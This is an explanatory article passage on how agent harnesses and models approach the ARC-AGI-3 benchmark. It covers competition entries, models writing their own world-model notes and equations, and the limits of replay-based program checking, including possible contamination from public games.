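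NVIDIA's agents reached 85.1% with a simpler design than the company's researchers had used before. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as an ordinary Python object. The developer writes some of its functions as normal code and leaves others blank, and a language model carries out the blank ones during the run. The model receives a short preview of each large piece of data but can run code on all of it. This would let an agent compare thousands of past screens without reading them into its context.

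On ARC-AGI-3, this agent writes reusable helper programs to model the game and saves what it learns to memory or text files. ARC Prize lists its cost as $332. DreamTeam, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, divided the work among six agents and scored 38.1% at a cost of $18,000. The entries are two months apart, so newer models may account for some of the difference.

### Smaller models in the prize competition

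Entries in ARC Prize's own competition run without internet access on a single graphics processor and have nine hours to finish, so they use much smaller models. In the round that ended on 30 June, Tufa Labs won first place with The Duck, according to ARC Prize's announcement of the first milestone prize. The Duck uses a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, which writes and runs Python as it plays. The harness deletes the oldest messages to make room for new ones. Tufa Labs found that hand-built tools made the model perform worse.

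The second-placed entry, Reki, shows a model pictures of the recent screens, asks for up to four actions at a time and updates a short written memory about every ten steps. It never writes code. If clicking a type of object never changes anything, a fixed rule stops the agent from clicking that type again for the rest of the level. This saves actions, but it could make the agent miss a mechanic that starts working only after another event. The third-placed entry has a similar design, with an option to propose several actions and choose among them, but that option was switched off in its best run.

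Frieder's competition agent saves its rejected guesses alongside its confirmed rules. The rejected guesses are worth keeping because an agent without them can return to a theory it has already disproved, as Opus 4.8 may have done in dc22. TELL, a community leaderboard entry that scored 43.9% on the public games, keeps a file of confirmed knowledge.

Small models may not do the testing that these designs depend on. *Guessing Without Momentum: A Language Model States the Rules but Skips the Test* (2026) studies a compressed Qwen model in a harness derived from a competition entry. The paper warns that changing the harness can make a model check its ideas more often without helping it complete more levels. Added descriptions take up context, checks take up computing time, and experiments use actions that count against the score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports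 a score of 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, far below what larger models achieve on the public ones.

### Notes and equations that nobody asked for

Some recent models write compact rules even when the harness doesn't prompt them to. GPT-6 Astra can't run code in the standard harness, but ARC Prize found that it invented a shorthand for each game. In s5i5, the note "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)" records where to click to shorten one part, turn another and lengthen a third. In wa30, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the turn number, the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it faces.

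The note from wa30 is a state abstraction that replaces 4,096 cells with a few values the model predicts it will need. The notes resemble the first steps of an executable world model, but no program runs them. If one of the rules is wrong, the model has to detect the contradiction itself.

When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, where it could write programs, Astra built a set of tools for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then others for combat and for guards that move. It also wrote one that compared its predictions with the game, so it had built the main parts of the loop itself.

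Opus 5's equations for reflections were the first that ARC Prize had seen a model write, according to The Decoder. A game like ar25 shows why an equation is useful. If a vertical mirror stands at column *m*, an object at column *x* has its reflection at

x′ = 2m − x.

With the mirror at column 31, an object at column 28 has its reflection at column 34. The same equation covers the movable mirror in level 2 if the model treats *m* as a variable. Moving the mirror one column to the right moves the reflection two columns to the right. An agent with this equation could work backwards from the target to the required mirror position.

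### Why a program can fit the record and still be false

Replay tests a program only on what the agent has already done. *Memento 3* (2026), which describes an agent that keeps both a written rulebook and a program, states that the record eliminates every model it contradicts but leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged. Replay therefore can't help the agent choose between the two revised rules for the lift.

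The refuelling stations in ls20 are a real example. Until the agent returns to a station it has already used, a program in which stations last forever matches the record as well as the true rule does. The agent therefore can't tell from a 100% replay score that its next plan depends on which rule is correct.

In the extreme case, a program could pass the replay perfectly by storing every recorded screen and repeating it, but it would be unable to predict anything new. Asking for simpler programs discourages this, and Rodionov's checker prints a warning whenever a program overrides part of the screen with a fixed picture. But the simplest rule that fits can also be wrong, as was the case with "Up adds two floors", the simplest rule after level 1 of the lift game.

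These methods also benefit from the design of ARC-AGI-3's games, which ARC Prize describes as deterministic, closed-ended and less complex than the real world. Because nothing happens by chance, one wrong prediction proves that a program is incomplete. If the lift stopped at a random floor, even a correct program would often predict the wrong one, and an agent that revised its rules each time would be reacting to chance. The agent would need a program that predicts probabilities, and many more observations to test it.

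Nearly all the scores for these harnesses come from the 25 public games, and several of the models came out after ARC Prize published those games. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name from the agents, but a model could still recognise a game from its screens. So a program that passes every replay check might contain rules the model remembered from its training data.
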